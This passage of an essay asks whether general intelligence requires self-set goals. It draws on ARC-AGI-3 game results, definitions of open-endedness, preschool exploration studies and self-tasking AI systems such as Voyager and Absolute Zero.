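Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. But it also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test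 can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

The foundation suspects that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, though nobody had told it that ARC files use 3 for green.

The rapid improvement makes it hard to argue that language models inherently lack the part of intelligence these games require. By September, models had mostly gained the ability they lacked in March, and the developers haven't said that this took a new kind of machine. The earlier models may have lacked some part of intelligence that the later ones have, or they may have lacked only a skill, which can improve quickly with practice. To tell which, researchers would have to test how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Ning's games are an early test of this, but his result is for a model from July.

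Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could solve the games. The result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out the rules and the goal. A supporter of the answering criterion can describe this as answering a question, although the player has to act to collect the evidence.

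### Working out a goal and setting one

The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". But the programmers of ls20 decided in advance what counts as winning, and the player has to find that out and can get it wrong. If she chose to trace a star with the block instead, she would be setting her own goal and couldn't be mistaken about it in the same way, but she would score nothing.

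The players also had an assigned goal from the start. The foundation told every model in the prompt, "Your goal is to win," and paid human testers $5 for each game they completed. A few testers gave up on the hard games and hurried through as many easy ones as they could, and the foundation excluded their sessions from the analysis.

Other descriptions of the games are more exact. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists "goal acquisition" among the things the games require, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three sets, players must "infer goals from sparse feedback".

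Inferring a goal is still more than most agent tests require. An employee who works out what her boss wants from a few hints is more useful than one who needs a list of tasks. But we couldn't tell from a score of 100% whether a system could set its own goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals". According to Faisal, the foundation's next test, due in early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas as well as use known ones.

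### Whether a fixed goal already limits intelligence

In *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas argue that a definition of general intelligence shouldn't begin with a goal. Definitions such as Legg and Hutter's start with an agent, an environment and a measure of success. Weinbaum and Veitas think this leaves out the most general part, which is how anything becomes an agent with aims. Their model is a child's mental development. A newborn starts with no list of problems to solve, and gradually learns to tell herself from other things, make sense of her surroundings and care about some of the things in them. They call this kind of process open-ended intelligence, and think a system that starts with a fixed goal has already lost some generality.

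Weinbaum and Veitas are right that a fixed goal gives a system no reason to learn what doesn't serve it. A shop manager who cares only about profit won't study local history unless it increases sales. But one goal can require very wide abilities. To keep a shop open for fifty years, she might have to understand law, fashion, bookkeeping and several generations of customers. Legg and Hutter's measure also covers every environment a computer can describe. And Weinbaum and Veitas describe how minds form, which is partly a different question, because most people would call an adult intelligent even if she hadn't formed a new aim in years.

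### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its products continue to be both novel and learnable to an observer. They are novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, products further in the future are eventually harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes a given later one easier to predict.

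Suppose a machine prints a card with black and white dots every day. An observer has seen the first t cards and tries to predict card T. Each dot she can only guess counts as one bit of error.

| What is on card T | Error after seeing t cards | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten dots every day | 0 | No | Yes |
| T new dots, all random | T | Yes | No |
| The previous card's dots plus one random dot | T − t | Yes | Yes |

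An observer of the third machine would have to guess 20 of the 30 dots on card 30 after seeing ten cards, but only five after seeing 25. With the second machine, she would have to guess all 30 however many cards she had seen.

Noise counts as novel here only because the cards keep getting longer. Every picture in ordinary television static has the same number of random dots, so later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and the static is neither novel nor learnable by the formal definition.

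The third machine shows a weakness in the definition, because it meets both conditions just by tossing a coin and keeping a list of the results. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which errors matter, so someone with no interest in the dots could exclude the machine. The definition then depends a good deal on what the observer finds interesting.

Open-endedness also doesn't require self-set goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within the narrow field of Go because its strategies surprised experts, who could then learn from them. Yet its developers gave it only one goal, to win at Go. Nor do self-set goals guarantee open-endedness. A child who decides to build the same tower every afternoon has set her own goal, but after a week her towers are no longer novel to anyone.

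### What children do when nobody gives them a task

Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz tested in 2007 whether preschoolers, who were nearly five on average, choose what to investigate.

1. An adult showed a child a box with two levers. Two toys could pop out of the top.
2. For some children, the adult and the child pressed both levers at the same time and both toys came up, so nobody could tell which lever moved which toy. Other children saw what each lever did separately.
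3. The adult brought out a second box that the child had never seen, and left the child to play for a minute.

Children who had seen the levers work separately mostly played with the new box. Those who had only seen the levers pressed together tended to go back to the old box, and they often found out what each lever did by playing with it.

Nobody had asked the children to find anything out. But a child alone with two levers may press them one at a time for no particular reason, so this isn't conclusive evidence that they were experimenting. In 2011, Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Schulz reported a clearer case. Preschoolers played with a machine that lit up when certain beads touched it. Some children had seen that only some beads worked, and then got two beads that were stuck together. A number of them stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, though nobody had shown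 them how. Children who had seen every bead work rarely tried to separate the two.

These children were trying to find something out, and one could say that evolution gave them that goal by making children curious. A later study by Junyi Chu and Schulz is harder to explain this way. Four- and five-year-olds fetched things efficiently when an adult needed something done, but when they were playing, they often chose a harder way than necessary. They plainly knew the easier way, but had given themselves a different goal. ARC-AGI-3 would penalise a player who did this, because it counts unnecessary moves as inefficient.

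Adults make up such goals too. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent games in a simulated room full of balls, blocks and furniture. The researchers wrote each game as a small program that scored a player's actions, then built a system that combined parts of these programs into new games. When its games were similar in kind to the human ones, human judges couldn't tell the two apart. The system could invent goals that people would accept as games without wanting to play them itself.

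### Machines that set their own tasks

Some AI systems set their own tasks and try to complete them. In 2023, a program called Voyager used GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed the next task, such as making a better pickaxe, and wrote code to do it. If the code worked, Voyager added it to a library of skills. But its designers had told it to discover as many different things as possible, so each task served an assigned goal.

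A 2025 system called Absolute Zero trained a language model on problems the model wrote for itself. Andrew Zhao and colleagues set it up roughly like this:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and records the output.
2. This can produce three kinds of problem. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples.
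3. The model tries to solve a proposed problem several times. Call its share of correct attempts r.
4. It gets a reward for each correct solution. For proposing the problem, it gets 1 − r, or nothing if it always fails or always succeeds.

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for proposing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it solves every time. This encourages the model to propose problems that are difficult but not impossible for it, so it has to invent harder ones as it improves.

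This raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on standard coding and mathematics tests by about ten points. The result was slightly better than that of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. This is good evidence that a system can learn from tasks it sets itself. But the designers chose the three kinds of problem and the reward, and the model couldn't decide to stop programming and study a different subject. They also measured its progress by how well it answered questions, so a supporter of the answering criterion can treat self-set tasks as a very good way to train a system to answer questions.

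In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider put six leading models into an agent loop with a lasting memory but no outside task, and ran the loop 18 times. Some models started projects and continued them over many steps. Others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

Nobody told these models which project to choose, so by the definition used here the projects look like self-set goals. But the loop kept calling the models, and they had been trained to produce something useful or interesting whenever they were called. They may have been guessing what a person running such an experiment would like to see, which would again be inferring a hidden goal. Szeider's results don't rule this out, and it's hard to think of an experiment that would.

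The same doubt applies to people to some extent, since children learn early which games adults admire. The clearest remaining difference is that children move freely between different kinds of goal. A child can give up on a tower halfway through, pretend the blocks are customers and then argue with them. None of these systems has shown that it can change goals so freely.

### Whether an intelligent system needs goals of its own

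A codebreaker might spend her career on messages that other people choose and her weekends doing whatever her family suggests. If she kept solving ciphers that nobody else could, it would be absurd to call her unintelligent.

One reply is that she could set her own goals but happens not to. Some patients seem to have lost most of this ability. In 1984, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three people with damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help start and select actions. Unlike EVR, who started plenty of things but managed them badly, these patients did almost nothing on their own initiative, although they had little or no trouble moving. They scored normally on tests of intellectual ability and could become active when someone else prompted them.

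Such patients are a better comparison for an idle language model than the codebreaker is. We would naturally describe them as intelligent people who have lost their initiative. As with EVR, a supporter of the goal criterion can reply that they developed their intelligence while they still had goals of their own, but they seem to have stayed intelligent after mostly losing those goals.

Other evidence links self-set problems to creativity. In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked about thirty art students to arrange some objects from a table and draw the result. Students who handled more objects and examined them more closely before starting tended to make drawings that judges found more original. They were also somewhat more likely to succeed as artists years later. Although the task was assigned, the students had to find much of the problem themselves.

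A stronger argument for self-set goals is that deciding what is worth doing takes intelligence. A manager who spends a month on an unnecessary loyalty scheme may do every step well and still have been foolish to start it. If a system always leaves such decisions to others, we have less evidence of how good its judgement is. But it could have good judgement without starting projects on its own, like the oracle that could say every morning what most needed doing.

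People show intelligence in solving problems as well as in choosing them. Cole took his number from Mersenne's list, and nobody thinks he was less intelligent for that.
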